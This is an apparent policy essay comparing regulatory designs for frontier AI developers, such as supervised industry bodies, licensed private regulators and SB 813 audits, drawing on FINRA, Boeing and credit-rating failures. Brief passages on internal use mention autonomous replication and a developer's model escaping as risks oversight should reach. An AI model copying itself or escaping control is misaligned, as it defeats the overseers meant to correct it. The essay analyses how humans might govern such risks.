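Hadfield and Clark would instead create a market in regulation. The government would set the results it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them, and every developer would have to hire one. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of those developers. He was working at OpenAI when he and Hadfield first published the idea (Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*).

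The regulators would compete on cost and convenience, but all would have to meet the government's standard. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to attract investment in better ways of testing models, which they doubt a public agency would invent. A regulator could also obtain licences in several countries, so governments would not first have to agree on one set of rules.

In one example, about biological weapons, the government would set up an expert group to license red-teaming companies, which look for dangerous abilities by attacking a model's safeguards. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its tests justify high confidence that attackers could not use a model to help make certain toxins. The expert group would keep checking the companies' work and could suspend or revoke their licences.

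Thomas objects that the group would have to run its own tests to know whether the companies' results were right, so the government would need much of the expertise it was trying to buy. Hadfield and Clark partly concede this. Their plan reduces the government's need for technical staff but does not remove it.

### Certification in return for legal protection

Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. A developer could choose a private body licensed by a government commission and submit to its standards and a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully.

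If the commission found a private body negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose its protection. Ball hoped this would discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body.

An early version of California's SB 813 offered developers a similar bargain, giving them civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later draft replaced immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which victims could try to disprove.

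The law California finally adopted on 9 September 2026 contains neither protection. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire these auditors, and those that do may not make payment depend on the result. If someone later sues, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said California had to take the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks (MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026)).

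The final version protects victims better than the early drafts, but it gives developers much less reason to take part. An Ohio bill may give them more reason. Hadfield and Freedman report in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that the bill would presume a developer had taken reasonable care if a licensed organization had verified that developer. They also expect insurers to charge verified developers less, and large customers to insist on verification.

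### One dangerous model under each design

Suppose a new model scores above the danger threshold on a test of how much it would help someone make a biological weapon. The developer considers its safeguards good enough and wants to release the model now because waiting three months would cost $2 billion.

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes | If a developer stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
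| **Supervised industry body** | The body, with the agency's approval | The body or outside auditors | The body, or the agency if the body fails to act | It breaks the law |
| **Licensed private regulators** | The government sets the results, and the regulators choose the methods | The regulator that the developer hires | The regulator can fine the developer, and the government can revoke the regulator's licence | It breaks the law |
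| **Ball's certification** | Licensed private bodies | The body that the developer chooses | The body withdraws its certificate | It has no special protection from lawsuits |
| **SB 813 as adopted** | The state sets criteria for auditors | An auditor, if the developer hires one | Nobody, under this law | Nothing happens |

Under Thomas's plan, the developer would have to submit the results of further safety tests. If they were inadequate, the industry body could demand better safeguards or block the release. If the developer released the model anyway, the body could suspend it and impose fines with the force of federal law. The agency could sue if the body did nothing. But a suspension would come too late for an open-weight model, since people would already have downloaded it.

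In Hadfield and Clark's market, the developer's private regulator would refuse to approve the model. The developer might then look for a more lenient regulator. If it found one, the government could later revoke that regulator's licence, but by then the model would be on sale. A rule against changing regulators after a failed test would prevent this, but it would also weaken the competition the plan relies on.

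Under Ball's plan, the developer could give up its certificate and release the model legally. Whether it would depends on how much the certificate's protection from liability is worth. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion disaster, the developer's expected liability was at most $1 billion, so protection from it would be worth less than the $2 billion the developer would gain by releasing the model now. Protection from more ordinary lawsuits might make the certificate worth keeping, but the incentive to keep it is weakest for the worst disasters.

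SB 813 would not require the developer to take the test. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, considers lawsuits inadequate for governing frontier AI and wants the government or neutral experts to be able to act before harm occurs. Only the two compulsory designs would let them do so.

### Scandals at FINRA

The industry regulator that became FINRA failed badly in the 1990s, when it did not stop dealers on the Nasdaq stock market from keeping trading gaps wide at their customers' expense. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994, two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that dealers in many leading stocks almost never used odd eighths, such as $10⅛ or $10⅜, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC later made the regulator reform its governance and reserve board seats for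 the public.

The supervisor could reform the regulator once outsiders had exposed the problem. But Christie and Schultz worked from trading data, and no comparable data exist on what developers do inside their labs. If members of an AI body quietly agreed to apply a safety rule loosely, outsiders would have much more trouble noticing.

Bernie Madoff's fraud shows that two layers of oversight can both fail. FINRA oversaw the brokerage run by Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, but the fraud took place in the same firm's investment business. The SEC had received detailed warnings about him for years, yet neither regulator uncovered the scheme before it collapsed in December 2008. FINRA then created an office for whistleblowers.

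Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, concludes that bodies like FINRA can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Thomas views them more favourably, noting that the SEC has repeatedly compared this model with alternatives and found that its advantages in expertise, flexibility and cost outweigh its weaknesses. Both positions require a public supervisor willing to overrule the industry.

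### Boeing checks its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees carry out many safety checks on its behalf, because it does not have enough engineers to do them all. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees on the company's payroll were supposed to represent the FAA in this work, under an FAA office of about 45 people.

New software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021, Boeing admitted as part of a $2.5 billion settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

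The FAA always had the strongest sanction, the power to ground any aircraft, but it did not help until officials learned of the danger. Hadfield and Clark blame oversight that was "grossly underfunded and inadequate", as government inspectors had reported before the crashes. CAISI could easily end up in the same position if Congress asked it to supervise an AI industry body without increasing CAISI's budget.

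Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would at least be separate from the developers they regulate, unlike Boeing's employees. But credit-rating agencies were separate companies too, yet they gave good ratings to risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks selling those investments usually paid for the ratings, and the agencies faced no formal government oversight and little legal liability. A private regulator that a developer hires and can replace would have a similar reason to please its client.

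### When the members are giants

FINRA can expel a small broker without disrupting the stock market. A similar body for AI that barred OpenAI would cut off more than a billion users and anger investors and government customers, so developers would doubt that it would do so. Suspending a single model is a more believable threat, because customers could go back to an older one.

The largest members would also have more influence over the body. If twelve developers each had a board seat, as Thomas proposes, it would take thirteen independent directors to outvote them. Rivals on the board might protect each other from strict rules, which the Nasdaq dealers' regulator failed to prevent. They might also use the rules against whichever company was ahead. Thomas recommends strong whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. He also sees an advantage in having few members, since a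 fraudster can hide among thousands of brokers more easily than a frontier developer can among a dozen.

The small number of frontier developers is a more serious problem for Hadfield and Clark's proposal. They argue that a government could oversee five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. But there are only about five frontier developers, so the government would have about as many organisations to watch as before. If those five hired three regulators between them, at least one regulator would have no more than one client and would have to close if that client left. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market with only two or three developers probably could not support competing regulators.

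Ball's threat to punish every developer certified by a lax body has the same weakness. It relies on developers to put pressure on each other, but a body with one large member has no one else to apply that pressure.

### Training and internal use

All three designs mainly deal with models that a company intends to release, so a developer could comply while using a dangerous model for its own research.

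Thomas's body could most easily extend its oversight to earlier stages of development, because developers with enough computing power or research spending would have to join even if they had no model to sell. Its rules could require members to report large training runs, test models during training and get approval before letting a model do research unsupervised. Thomas includes threats from autonomous AI among the body's concerns, but his detailed example begins just before release. Congress would have to give the body explicit authority over earlier stages and a right to inspect.

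Private regulators could also cover developers' internal use of models if the government made that one of the required results. Hadfield and Freedman list autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself without human help, among the risks a government might ask verifiers to assess. A verifier would need access to models the developer had not released, which a contract limited to finished products would not allow.

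Ball's bargain does not cover a developer's internal use of its models. If a developer's own model escaped and harmed someone, the developer could still be liable, and certification would not reduce that liability, so it would gain little by letting a certifier examine its internal work. Under SB 813, an auditor may check the internal controls that state law requires, and SB 53 requires large developers to address the risks of using models internally. A voluntary audit could therefore cover some of this work, but the developer could decline it.

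### A standards body without the state

For a few months in 2026, the United States seemed to be moving toward a supervised body. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one that would test frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). The Trump administration was considering a similar regulator (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft the plan, and the new body would have reported to the SEC, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*.

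OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea for a standards body (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). The three companies had originally wanted federal oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026), but by the end of the month they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

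In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the president controls. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic lends some support to that argument. But Congress could create an independent supervisor with its own powers. Without a supervisor, the new authority could not make Meta join or stop a member from leaving, and its members would have no special protection from antitrust law if they agreed to slow down.

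Congress could add the missing powers later, as it did with the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange had made rules for its own members for more than a century before Congress put it under the SEC's supervision in 1934, five years after the Wall Street crash.
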